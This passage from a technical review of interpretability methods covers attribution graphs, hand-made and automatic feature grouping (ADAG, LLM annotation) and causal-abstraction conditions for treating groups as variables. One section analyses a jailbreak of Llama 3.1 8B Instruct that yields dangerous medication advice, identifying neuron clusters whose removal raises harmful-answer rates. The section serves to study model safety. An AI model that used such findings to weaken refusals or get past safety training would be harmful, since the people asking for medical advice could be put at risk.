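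An alternative, iterative patching, recomputes the features inside the range so that indirect effects can develop there, but errors can build up with each round. Hanna and colleagues' tool uses this method by default, but they chose the constrained version to repeat the Texas–California swap on Gemma 2 2B. Over layers 16 to 21, they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their values on the Oakland prompt. "Sacramento" became the most likely next word at 30%, while "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%.

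*Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced that users of the Neuronpedia website could steer supernodes directly in a graph, without programming. In Lin's demonstration on the Dallas prompt, suppressing the "capital" group made the model answer "Texas", and suppressing the "Texas" group made it answer "Albany", the capital of New York. Each intervention removed one step of the reasoning and left the other in place, which is much better evidence for two separate steps than a garbled answer would have been.

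### An acronym, a sport and a sum

The diagram for the acronym has one path for each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". The features for each word promote a group of features for saying its first letter in the right position, and these lead to groups such as "say DA_" and "say DAG". "National" has very little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph can't show.

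Steering by −1 largely confirmed the diagram. Suppressing the group for a word weakened the group for its first letter, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_". If the effect on "say DA_" passes through the letter groups, that result is more informative because it tests an indirect effect. But suppressing "say DA_" by −1 had only a minor effect on the output. This helps explain the similarly weak effect of the single "say _A" feature, which works through "say DA_".

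In the second case, the same model completes the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence. One path runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general. The other runs from Michael Jordan to features about basketball, which promote "basketball" and suppress "football".

The "Michael Jordan" group is loose. It contains features for the name "Michael", a first-layer feature for the full name, features for other celebrities, and features that respond to both Michael Jordan and unrelated things. One of these is more active on "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". Ameisen and colleagues include it because it shares the relevant facet on this prompt.

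Suppressing either the "Michael Jordan" group or the "sport" group had a large effect on the output and a relatively small effect on the other group, as the researchers expected of parallel paths. Suppressing the intermediate "basketball discussion" group also had a large effect. These experiments support the two paths, but they don't show that the "synergy" feature belongs in its group, because suppressing the group without that feature could give much the same result.

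For the third case, Ameisen and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Haiku and the prompt "calc: 36+59=". Arithmetic has an advantage here, because they could record each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and so see exactly when it is active within that domain. (Working only from ordinary text examples, they had mislabelled several of the features.)

The graph splits the sum into separate pathways. One pathway handles the last digits. In it, a "_6" group and a "_9" group feed the "_6 + _9" lookup-table features, which promote sums that end in 5. Other pathways work with approximate sizes and estimate the sum at about 92. Combining the last digit with this estimate gives 95.

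Suppressing the "_6" group weakened the whole last-digit pathway and left the approximate one mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. Suppressing the "_9" group instead produced 91. Both answers support the separation of the pathways, since the tens digit survived and only the last digit changed. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. The 98 would fit the model adding the remaining 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but by the same logic the second answer should have been 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2.

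The reverse experiment gave a consistent result. Suppressing the groups for the approximate size of either number weakened the later size groups but did not affect the last-digit pathway. Suppressing the "_6 + _9" group spread the model's probabilities over a range of about five numbers, and suppressing the final group for sums ending in 95 spread them further.

### A diagnosis

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applies the procedure to less tidy behaviour. In one case, Lindsey and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Haiku about a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and mildly elevated liver enzymes. They asked which one other symptom to check for. The model's most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

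The prompt never mentions preeclampsia, but several features for it are active. Some respond most strongly to the word itself, some to discussions of its symptoms, and others to any text about the condition. Lindsey and colleagues grouped them because each suggests that the model represents preeclampsia in some way. In the graph, the group's strongest input comes from pregnancy features, followed by blood pressure features. The group promotes features for further symptoms, including the two in the model's answers.

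When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the group, the features for those symptoms switched off. The most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder and bile duct disorders, for which the model also had active features. This shift to a rival diagnosis is good evidence that the group carried information specific to preeclampsia. But the group mixes features for the disease with features for its symptoms, so the experiment doesn't establish that the model first reached a diagnosis and then derived the symptoms from it. They present the experiment as a single, brief case study.

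The researchers chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not keep redrawing a group until the experiment worked. The cases are still not representative, because the paper concentrates on successes.

### Time and judgement

According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained person can sometimes spot the key mechanisms of a graph in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours. Validation can take longer. They estimate that they get satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they try. If the failures take as long as the successes, each useful graph takes four to eight hours of work before validation. Hanna and colleagues still described creating supernodes as "highly manual" in November 2025.

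Besides the labour and the likely loss of information, Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their grouping is ad hoc and somewhat subjective. They don't measure how coherent the groups are, and leave readers to judge whether the groups make sense.

Hand-made groups are also hard to reuse across prompts. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and identified 27 features in the groups that the three languages seemed to share. Twenty of these were active on all three prompts, but only ten remained after pruning in all three graphs. A researcher who grouped each graph separately would have listed different members each time for what may be the same mechanism.

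## How algorithms group features

Two methods from 2026 automate the grouping that researchers otherwise do by hand, but they rest on different ideas of what makes components alike. ADAG, a system that Aryaman Arora and colleagues released in April, groups neurons with similar causes and effects. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, have a language model group features whose written descriptions seem to belong together. (A third method, in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, groups features by their responses to specially written prompts.)

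### Attribution profiles

ADAG works with the model's own MLP neurons. This avoids the distortions of dictionary training, although neurons are harder to label. For each neuron, ADAG computes an attribution profile with two parts. The input attribution measures how much each token in the prompt contributes to the neuron's activation. The output contribution measures how much the neuron adds to the score of each candidate next token. For a neuron with activation $u$, these are

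$\text{in}_i = \sum_d x_{i,d}\,\dfrac{\partial u}{\partial x_{i,d}}$ and $\text{out}_k = u\,\dfrac{\partial y_k}{\partial u}$,

where $x_i$ is the vector with which token $i$ enters the model, $d$ runs over that vector's entries, and $y_k$ is the score of candidate $k$. If a neuron has an activation of 2, and each unit of activation adds 1.5 to the score of "Austin" and takes 0.5 from the score of "Texas", its contributions are 3 and −1.

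Derivatives only describe small changes, so in an ordinary network they can be a very poor estimate of a neuron's total contribution. ADAG therefore computes them in a linearized copy of the model that gives the same output on the prompt, similar to the local replacement model used to build an attribution graph. In this copy, the contributions of all residual stream entries at a given layer add up exactly to the output score.

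ADAG computes the profiles over a set of related prompts, such as the same question about many U.S. cities. It leaves out the special token at the start of every text because that token receives most of the attribution in later layers. It then compares the neurons in pairs and gives each pair one similarity score for its inputs and one for its outputs. A score of 1 means the same pattern, and −1 means the opposite pattern.

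### Keeping opposed neurons apart

The two scores then have to be combined, and an ordinary average does this badly. Suppose two neurons both get their input mainly from "Dallas", but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it. Their input similarity might be 0.9 and their output similarity −0.8, which averages to 0.05. The opposed pair would therefore score slightly higher than two neurons with nothing in common, which average 0. With milder opposition, it would score much higher.

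ADAG uses the harmonic mean instead:

$s = \dfrac{2\, s_{in}\, s_{out}}{s_{in} + s_{out}}$.

The harmonic mean only makes sense for numbers that aren't negative, so opposed effects count as a similarity of 0, which makes the whole score 0 however similar the inputs are. When a pair has both similar inputs and similar effects, the score is only slightly below the ordinary average. For similarities of 0.9 and 0.6, the harmonic mean is 0.72 and the ordinary average is 0.75.

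The next step is spectral clustering, which treats the neurons as points in a network and the similarities as the strengths of the links between them. If $A$ is the matrix of similarities and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with each neuron's total similarity to all the others, the method computes the eigenvectors of a normalized version of $D - A$. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues give each neuron its coordinates. Neurons that are strongly linked, directly or through other neurons, have similar coordinates, so a standard clustering algorithm can then sort them into groups.

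The ADAG paper compares this procedure with simpler ones by counting the pairs of neurons that share a cluster but have opposed effects. With 16 clusters, the share of such pairs was 0.1% for ADAG and 14.4% for k-means, which assigns each neuron to the nearest of 16 average profiles. A low share makes it safer to scale a whole group at once. However, ADAG's definition of similarity largely rules out opposed pairs, so its low figure is not independent evidence that the members of a cluster work as a unit.

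The developers also choose the number of clusters by hand. They used 64 for questions about capitals, 256 for addition and 20 for a study of medical advice. A different number would produce different clusters, so although the algorithm assigns the individual neurons, the result still depends on the researcher's judgement about how coarse the grouping should be.

### From clusters to labels

Up to this point, ADAG does not use the neurons' meanings. It then has language models write two descriptions of each cluster, one of the tokens that drive it and one of the tokens it promotes or suppresses. ADAG scores each description by how well another language model can use it to predict the cluster's attributions, and keeps the best of several attempts. On hand-made groups from a graph of the Dallas question, the model-written input descriptions scored about as well as an expert's, and the output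 descriptions scored far better than the expert's.

The last step condenses both descriptions into a label of one to three words, such as "Dallas Texas". Clusters that suppress something get labels such as "not[southern capitals]". These labels are the least stable part of the method. One cluster appears as "Huntington state names" in one of the developers' lists and as "West North" in another.

### Switching off clusters

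To test the clusters, the developers asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They then set the activations of one cluster at a time to zero.

| Cluster set to zero | Most likely answer | Probability of "Austin" |
|---|---|---|
| none | Austin | 96.5% |
| "Dallas Texas" | Austin | 52.7% |
| "capital city first token" | Texas | 0.2% or less |
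| "capital city initiation" | Austin | 87.9% |
| "not[southern capitals]" | Austin | 98.4% |

Without the "capital city first token" cluster, the model named the state instead of its capital, as it did when researchers suppressed hand-made "capital" groups. Without the "Dallas Texas" cluster, "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1% and "Atlanta" to 11.8%, so the model seems to have lost information about which state the question concerned. "Austin" was still the most likely answer, however, so this cluster fails the but-for test as an explanation of why the model answered "Austin" at all.

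The remaining clusters had very little effect. Of the 25 that the developers zeroed on this prompt, 22 left "Austin" between 94% and 98.5%. Many of these are about other states. Grouping therefore didn't solve the problem of weak contributors here, because most of the groups are weak too.

A cluster's effect also varies by prompt. Zeroing the "state name bias" cluster barely affected the answer "Austin". On the matching question about Los Angeles, it reduced "Sacramento" to 74%, while zeroing most other clusters left it above 90%. On a question whose answer is Atlanta, the model tends to answer "Georgia", and zeroing the same cluster was the only one of 20 interventions that made "Atlanta" the top answer.

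The developers repeated the experiment on Qwen3 32B, a larger model, with clearer results. Zeroing the "Austin Dallas capital" cluster cut the probability of "Austin" from almost 100% to 2.6%, but zeroing a cluster labelled "Sacramento S-capitals" cut it to 1.0%. The developers describe the second cluster as representing capitals in general, so its label would have misled anyone who used labels to choose which clusters to test.

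Addition gave the weakest result. For 18 + 24, the developers zeroed or doubled each of more than fifty clusters, and the model's top answer was 42 every time. Zeroing "sums near 42", the cluster whose label best fits the answer, left the probability of 42 at 93.8%. The developers also plotted which sums each cluster is active on, and the patterns fit earlier evidence that this model adds by combining many rough rules. If it does, no single cluster should be necessary, just as none of the seven features behind "Austin" was necessary.

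### A case of harmful medical advice

ADAG's developers also studied a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past a model's safety training, that sometimes leads Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give dangerous advice about medication. Other researchers had already tested 150 rewordings of the prompt, with success rates from 0% to 88.5%. The developers traced the model's computation on every version and sorted the neurons into 20 clusters. Then, using the original prompt, they multiplied each cluster's activations by 0 or 2, sampled 50 answers each time, and had another language model judge whether the advice was harmful. Without any intervention, 28% of the answers were judged harmful.

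The table shows six of the clusters. The correlation is between how strongly the method attributes the output to the cluster on each rewording and how often that rewording succeeded.

| Cluster | Correlation with harm | Harmful answers when zeroed | Harmful answers when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pills safety redirect" | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| reaction to an emotive word in the prompt | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
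| "medication safety deflection" | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| "urgent medication reminders" | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| "not[medication recall advice]" | +0.67 | 40% | 22% |
| "advice safety refusal" | +0.74 | 46% | 42% |

Removing either of the first two clusters has the effect its correlation would suggest. The "pills safety redirect" cluster, which has only 13 neurons, is more prominent on rewordings that fail, and removing it raises the rate of harmful answers to 88%. The cluster that reacts to an emotive word is more prominent on rewordings that succeed, and removing it reduces harm.

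In the other four rows, the correlation and the effect of zeroing have inconsistent signs. "Medication safety deflection" is also more prominent on rewordings that fail, so it looks protective, but zeroing it eliminated harmful answers. The same is true of "urgent medication reminders". The developers suspect that this cluster supports following instructions in general. That could explain the result even if the cluster has nothing to do with harm, because a model that stops following instructions also stops following harmful ones.

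Across the 20 clusters, the correlation correctly predicted the direction of the effect of zeroing for eight and incorrectly for eleven. Zeroing the remaining cluster didn't change the rate. Several of the changes are small compared with the sampling error of about six percentage points, so the exact count is unreliable, but the correlations were clearly a poor guide to what each cluster does. A cluster can correlate with harm across prompts just because it is prominent on the same rewordings as another cluster that affects the rate. Labels can also mislead, since "Advice safety refusal" sounds protective but has the strongest positive correlation with harm.

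Ten clusters raised the rate of harmful answers both when zeroed and when doubled, so disturbing the model in almost any way may weaken its refusals a little. An increase from 28% to 40% is therefore weak evidence about a cluster's particular role. The results for the first two clusters are much stronger evidence, because the effects are large and doubling moved the rate in the opposite direction from zeroing (though only slightly for "pills safety redirect").

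### Grouping features by their descriptions

Patel and colleagues take a much simpler approach. They build attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B using transcoder features and have GPT-5 mini, a small language model from OpenAI, describe each feature. It sees five texts on which the feature is active, along with the tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses. The same model then groups the features in three phases:

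1. It reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, proposes named groups and sorts the features into them.
2. It goes through the remaining features in batches of 50. It assigns each one to an existing group, leaves it ungrouped or, rarely, creates a new group.
3. It reviews the result, drops irrelevant groups, merges equivalent ones and moves misplaced features.

In every phase, the model also receives the original prompt and the three most likely next tokens, so that it can group features by the distinctions that matter for that prompt. On the Dallas prompt, for example, it may merge the neighbouring states into one group but keep Texas separate. The instructions also require it to separate features that represent a concept from features that promote the word for it, and to give features that suppress the word a group of their own. Features for grammar and punctuation normally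 stay ungrouped.

The whole procedure costs about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one of 585, which is cheap enough to search for interesting graphs in bulk. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, had a stronger model rate them, and looked at the ten rated highest, two of which they considered interesting. In one, the text was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", and Gemma continued with "Fork". Groups of features for rivers were active although the text never mentions water. When allowed to continue, the model produced "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may already have been planning to name a river.

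### Are the groups as good as human ones?

Patel and colleagues compared their groups with human ones on 15 graphs that Hanna and colleagues had annotated by hand. They had a language model summarize each group from its members' descriptions, then ran two tests. In feature detection, a language model gets the summary and ten feature descriptions and must pick the one that belongs to the group. In text detection, it gets the summary and ten texts and must pick the five that activate features in the group. The wrong options come from ungrouped features in the same graph.

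| Groups | Feature detection | Text detection | Features grouped per graph | Features per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 34 | 5 |
| automatic, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 27 | 4 |
| automatic, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 49 | 7 |
| automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 208 | 26 |
| random | 22.1% | 54.7% | | |
| guessing | 10% | 50% | | |

Automatic and human groups are both far more coherent than random ones. The automatic groups lead by a wide margin in feature detection, but this test favors them because it checks whether the features' descriptions fit together, and the method sorts features by those descriptions. A person who groups two features because of their edges gets no credit if the descriptions differ. Text detection uses the activating texts instead, and there the two kinds score nearly the same. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the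 human groups scored slightly higher, at 72.0% against 70.9%.

The jump to 93.4% may also have occurred because fewer of the wrong options fit the group. When the method has sorted only the top 50 or 100 features, the wrong options can include unsorted features that would fit. Few of these remain once it has sorted every feature.

A better test is whether the groups include a step known to exist. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about U.S. states and half about countries. The method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. Of the other three, it missed relevant features in two, and the pruned graph for the third had none.

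The language model that groups the features has learned that Dallas is in Texas, and it receives both the question and the answer. This could bias it toward finding a "Texas" group whether or not Gemma uses one. It is instructed to take names only from the feature descriptions, but that doesn't rule out the bias, since the model that writes the descriptions also receives the prompt.

Steering can test the groups without relying on names. Setting the groups for the intermediate step to zero made the correct answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely, whether or not Gemma had originally answered the prompt correctly. This is good evidence that the groups contain features that matter, but not that every member matters or that the method found every important feature. Steering random groups of the same size would show how much of the effect is specific to these features.

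### What each method can miss

Features with similar descriptions can have different effects, as the two features for green in *Circuits Updates* showed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that explanations based on the texts that most activate a feature are correlational, not causal. In the steering tests of *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), descriptions based on activating texts failed to capture the features' effects on the output. Descriptions based on the tokens a feature promotes captured these effects better, and combining both kinds of description worked best overall. Patel and colleagues' method uses both kinds of evidence, but its instructions treat the activating texts as primary.

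A feature with a very clear description doesn't necessarily have a strong effect. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined ten features that each respond mainly to one person's name. The feature for "Sid" was the most selective, with a ratio of 321 to 1, but ablating it had a smaller effect (0.34) than ablating the feature for "Carol" (0.60), whose ratio was about 14 to 1. Selectivity and effect had a correlation of −0.56 across the ten features. This sample is too small to establish that more selective features generally have weaker effects, but it is evidence against the assumption that they have stronger ones.

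Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores each feature's layer and token position in the graph, and how influence flows between features. It could therefore merge two features with the same description even if one is active early in the prompt and has no path to the other. It can also separate features that work together. One feature in their Dallas graph responds to "capital" in the financial sense, as in loans and capital markets. It might still help the model produce a capital city on this prompt, and a person following the edges might group it with the other "capital" features. But the instructions require the language model that does the grouping to keep it separate, because its description refers to another meaning of the word. On arithmetic, the descriptions were too coarse to reveal the model's known method.

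The method also leaves many features ungrouped. In the denser graphs, it grouped about 208 of roughly 585. The rest had descriptions that seemed vague, grammatical or unrelated to the prompt, but each had enough influence to remain after pruning. If part of an answer comes from many weak features without clear meanings, this method will mostly hide them.

The problem is worse for neurons. Patel and colleagues also applied their method to neuron graphs built with ADAG's software, using the same 100 questions about capitals. It grouped 21.6% of the neurons, compared with 60.2% of the transcoder features. On a question about Burlington, it found a "Vermont" group among the transcoder features but not among the neurons. They suggest that many neurons don't represent a clean concept. ADAG can still group such neurons because its method doesn't depend on interpreting them. But its clustering step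 has to assign every neuron to a cluster, even one that is unlike all the others.

Because ADAG compares inputs and outputs, it can also merge separate steps of a chain. Suppose neurons for Dallas feed neurons for Texas, which promote "Austin". Both sets trace back to the token "Dallas" and forward to "Austin", so their profiles may be similar even though their roles differ. The "Dallas Texas" cluster could be such a merger. Researchers who group by hand draw Dallas and Texas as separate boxes, and the descriptions in Patel and colleagues' graph also distinguish the city from the state.

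The seven features behind "Austin" would be a hard case for both methods. All seven have the same effect on the output, but if they are separate heuristics that respond to different parts of the prompt, their input similarity would be close to 0. The harmonic mean of their input and output similarities would then also be close to 0, so ADAG would tend to split them up. A language model would group them together if their descriptions all read "promotes Austin". If the descriptions mentioned Texan law, state governments and music festivals, it would probably split them too, and might drop a few as irrelevant. Treating the seven as one variable would require them to be interchangeable in the model's computation, and neither algorithm checks this.

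## When a group can be treated as a single causal variable

A group of features can be treated as a single variable only if setting it to a given value has the same effects regardless of which combination of member values produces that value. Many groups that seem natural fail this requirement, and the best-known example comes from medicine.

### Total cholesterol

Total blood cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. A diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL can therefore change the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart. Researchers once thought that the total was an important cause of heart disease. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) describes the conflicting results of experiments with diets that changed the total. A higher total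 increased heart disease in some experiments and reduced it in others.

Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call an intervention ambiguous if the value it sets leaves open the values of the underlying variables that do the causal work. They illustrate this with invented numbers, in which the levels of HDL and LDL are independent of each other:

| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of population | Risk of heart disease |
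|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 48% | 40% |
| high | low | medium | 12% | 10% |
| low | high | medium | 32% | 80% |
| high | high | high | 8% | 30% |

The risk in this population is about 48%. Setting everyone's total to "medium" could cut it to 10% or raise it to 80%, depending on how it is done. A randomized trial wouldn't reveal the problem. If the drug worked by raising HDL, doctors would see a risk of 10%, and the data wouldn't show that another drug with the same effect on the total could give 80%. Spirtes and Scheines think the most informative answer to "What does a medium total do?" is the whole range of possible effects, unless someone knows how the change will come about.

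They then change the numbers so that the risk is 10%, 30% or 80% for a low, medium or high total, whichever kind of cholesterol makes it up. Setting the total now has a definite effect on heart disease. But it has no definite effect on another disease in their example, which occurs in 90% of people with high HDL and 20% with low HDL. A sum can be a proper causal variable for one effect and not for another.

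"Halving the Texas group" is ambiguous in the same way. A researcher could halve the activation of every member or switch off half of the members, and the two might affect the rest of the network differently.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction makes the requirement exact. It relates two causal models of the same system, a fine one and a coarse one. A map $\tau$ takes each state of the fine model to a state of the coarse model, for instance from seven activations to their sum. A second map $\omega$ translates interventions on the fine variables into interventions on the coarse ones. A researcher can then predict the coarse result of a fine intervention by two routes. One is to intervene in the fine model, let it run, and apply $\tau$ to the outcome. The other is to translate the intervention first and run the coarse model. The coarse model is an abstraction of the fine one if both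 routes always give the same result:

$\tau(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(\tau_U(u), \omega(i))$.

Here $M_L(u, i)$ is the state of the fine model after intervention $i$ under background conditions $u$ (such as the prompt), $M_H$ is the coarse model, and $\tau_U$ translates the background conditions. The equation must hold for all background conditions and all interventions the researcher allows.

Rubenstein and colleagues introduced a version of this condition for probability distributions, called an exact transformation. They let the researcher choose $\omega$ separately from $\tau$, requiring only that $\omega$ cover every coarse intervention and respect the order in which interventions can build on each other. Beckers and Halpern (2018) show in *Abstracting Causal Models* that this is too permissive. If the background conditions never vary and the only allowed intervention is to do nothing, two unrelated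 models count as exact transformations of each other. They therefore derive $\omega$ from $\tau$. A fine intervention counts as setting a coarse variable to a value only if $\tau$ maps the fine states it leaves possible onto exactly the coarse states in which the variable has that value.

Constructive abstraction is the form of causal abstraction closest to supernodes. It sorts the fine variables into sets that don't overlap, one for each coarse variable, plus a set of leftovers that the coarse model leaves out. Each coarse variable is computed only from its own set. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) restates the definition for neural networks, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) still treats it as central and particularly useful for AI models. In an attribution graph, the supernodes would be the sets and the pruned nodes would be the leftovers.

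Beckers and Halpern give the example of 99 voters in three groups of 33, where the members of each group respond alike to political advertisements. The coarse model keeps only each group's total vote. Setting all 33 votes in a group fixes its total, so it counts as an intervention on the group. Setting only one person's vote has no counterpart in the coarse model, because the group's total could still take almost any value.

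The seven features behind "Austin" pass the test if the coarse variable $G$ is the number of active features, because the score equals $G$ in all 128 combinations of the seven features being on or off. Strictly speaking, ablating a single feature is like setting one person's vote. But since the seven don't affect each other, ablating one on this prompt leads to the same state as setting that feature to 0 and the other six to 1, which sets $G$ to 6.

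The group can't be treated as a variable with only two values, "on" if any member is active and "off" otherwise, because "on" would cover both a state with a score of 1, where the rival wins, and a state with a score of 7, where "Austin" wins. The legitimate variable has eight values. This matters because readers of a diagram with one box per group may well think of the group as simply on or off.

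Beckers and Halpern warn against merging $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ into $X + Y + Z$ if different settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes. The variables in a group have to "work the same way" under the allowed interventions. We can state this condition exactly for an attribution graph.

### Proportional outgoing weights

The following derivation uses the definition of abstraction and the edge formula of attribution graphs, and is not a result from one of these papers.

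Take a group of $n$ features with activations $a_1, \dots, a_n$. With attention and normalisation frozen, the group's total contribution to a later node $t$ is a weighted sum,

$I_t = w_{t1}a_1 + \dots + w_{tn}a_n$.

In matrix form this is $I = Wa$, where $W$ has a row for each later node and a column for each member. For a single number $G$ to stand for the group, any two settings of the activations that give the same $G$ must also give the same $I_t$ at every later node.

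Suppose two columns of $W$ are not multiples of each other. The two members can then push the later nodes in two independent directions, and one number that changes continuously with the activations can't keep track of both. (A discontinuous map could do it, for example by interleaving the digits of two numbers, which is one reason to restrict the maps that count.) All the columns must therefore be proportional, which makes $W$ a matrix of rank one: $w_{ti} = v_t g_i$. The contribution then becomes

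$I_t = v_t(g_1a_1 + \dots + g_na_n) = v_t G$,

so $G$ is a weighted sum of the activations, and each later node receives a fixed multiple of it.

Two groups of two members each show the difference. Each member has one weight to a first later node and one to a second.

| Weights of the two members | Activations | Effect on first node | Effect on second node |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) and (4, 2) | (2, 0) | 4 | 2 |
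| (2, 1) and (4, 2) | (0, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| (2, 1) and (4, −2) | (2, 0) | 4 | 2 |
| (2, 1) and (4, −2) | (0, 1) | 4 | −2 |

If a group's two members have weights (2, 1) and (4, 2) to two nodes, the second member has the same effects as the first but twice as strong, so the two merge without loss into $G = a_1 + 2a_2$. If the weights are instead (2, 1) and (4, −2), the activations $(a_1, a_2) = (2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both contribute 4 to the first node, but the former contributes 2 to the second node and the latter −2. Knowing only the group's contribution to the first node is therefore not enough to tell whether the group raised or lowered the second.

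This condition is stricter than the rules researchers use when they group by hand. They prefer members whose effects on later nodes have the same sign, but two members with weights of (2, 1) and (1, 2) on two later nodes meet that rule even though their weights are not proportional. If the second node needs an input of 1.5 to become active, one unit of the second member will activate it and one unit of the first will not. ADAG's output similarity comes closer to the condition, but it covers only effects on the candidate output tokens, so two neurons could have similar effects on those tokens and still act on different intermediate steps.

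The condition also places no constraint on incoming edges. Features that respond to Texan law, state governments and music festivals can form one variable if they affect everything downstream in the same way. Separating them by input, as ADAG would, may help explain why they are active, but it isn't needed for the group to have well-defined effects.

If $W$ has rank three, the group needs three numbers, however many members it has. A measure of how well one number represents the group can also mislead. Suppose two members have weights (2, 1) and (4, −2) to two nodes. The best rank-one approximation accounts for 88% of the sum of the squared weights, but it gives the first member a negative weight to the second node, when the actual weight is positive.

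### One effect, or several effects merged

With only one later node, $W$ has a single row, so its rank is one (unless all its weights are zero). Any group can then be treated as one variable, its total contribution to that node. This is why the seven features behind "Austin" could be grouped. They could have been grouped with unequal edges too, as long as $G$ summed their contributions rather than just counting them. *Structural causal models for macro-variables in time-series* (2018) proves a related result for linear processes in time. If the aggregate's weights match the effect of interest, that effect depends only on the value an intervention gives the aggregate. But the same features usually have other effects too, and an aggregate weighted for one effect may be ambiguous for the others.

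Merging the effects also relaxes the condition. Rubenstein and colleagues consider a set of causes and a set of effects joined by linear equations. They prove that replacing each set by its average is an exact transformation if each cause has the same total weight over all the effects. For example, two causes with weights of (3, 1) and (1, 3) on two effects meet this condition, since both pairs add up to 4. Raising either cause by 1 raises the sum of the effects by 4. The individual effects still depend on which cause is raised, but the coarse model no longer includes them.

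A coarse diagram can thus be consistent even though its supernodes hide differences, provided that the supernodes downstream hide the same differences. So researchers can't judge a supernode by itself, because splitting another one further downstream can turn it from a well-defined variable into an ambiguous one.

The edges that Ameisen and colleagues draw between supernodes don't depend on this condition. Each edge adds up the contributions that the members actually made on the prompt, so it is a correct record of that run for any grouping. But using the edges to predict what would happen if the group were half as strong requires either proportional weights or a particular way of weakening the members.

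### What freezing leaves out

The derivation treats the weights as constants, which is true only while attention patterns and normalisation stay frozen. The thresholds of later features don't invalidate it, because two settings with the same $G$ give those features the same input and so have the same effect on which of them are active.

Normalisation is different because it divides the residual stream vector by a number that grows with the vector's length. Suppose two features have the same direct effect on every later node, but one also adds a component of length 10 in a direction that those nodes ignore. If the vector had length 10 before, its length grows to about 14, and normalisation shrinks every signal in it by about 29%. The two features would look interchangeable in the frozen graph, even though they have different effects in the running model.

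Attention can also separate two features with proportional weights. If one of them affects where a later attention head attends, increasing its activation changes which information reaches the final position, and so changes the weights themselves. Ameisen and colleagues keep the original attention patterns when they steer a supernode, so their experiments can't show whether the group would still act as one variable if attention could change.

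### When the condition nearly holds

Exact proportionality will be rare in a real network. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, argue that coarse models in science are generally only approximate. They measure the error as the largest disagreement between the two routes from a fine intervention to a coarse outcome, over all allowed interventions and background conditions. If there are several ways to translate the background conditions, they use the best one. A coarse model is an $\alpha$-approximate abstraction if this error is at most $\alpha$, and an exact abstraction if $\alpha = 0$.

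The worst case can be a harsh standard because it includes very unlikely ways of carrying out a coarse intervention. Beckers and colleagues give the example of setting a room to 70°F. In principle, someone could superheat one corner and freeze the rest so that the average comes out right, but no ordinary heater does that, and a fan usually keeps the air fairly even. They therefore allow a probability distribution over the ways of carrying out each coarse intervention, average the error over that distribution, and take the worst case only over the coarse interventions.

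Suppose the coarse variable for the group with weights (2, 1) and (4, −2) is the group's effect on the first node, and a researcher sets it to 4. If activations can't be negative, the effect on the second node can be anywhere from −2 to 2, so predicting 0 minimizes the largest possible error.

- In the worst case, the prediction is off by 2.
- If all the mixtures of the two members that give 4 are equally likely, it is off by 1 on average.
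- If the activations were (1, 0.5) on the prompt and the researcher only ever scales both by the same factor, the effect on the second node is always 0 and the prediction is never wrong.

The group and its weights are identical in all three cases. Researchers usually steer a supernode by scaling every member by the same factor. This can't reveal that a group is ambiguous, because each value of the factor has one set of effects, whatever the members are. Only experiments that vary the members separately can expose the difference.

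The choice of distribution is a weak point. Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2023), in *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding*, object that researchers will struggle to agree on a distribution when there are many fine variables, and that individual interventions may miss the intended result even if they achieve it on average. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) draws coarse interventions at random and samples a compatible fine state for each. The measured error then depends on how the sampling treats states that would hardly ever occur, such as the room with one scorching corner.

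The choice of distance also depends on the purpose. Beckers and colleagues let researchers give a variable no weight if they don't care about errors in it. Someone who only wants to know why a model answered "Austin" could ignore the group's other effects, but someone planning to suppress the group in a deployed model would need to count them.

### Merging states with the same effects

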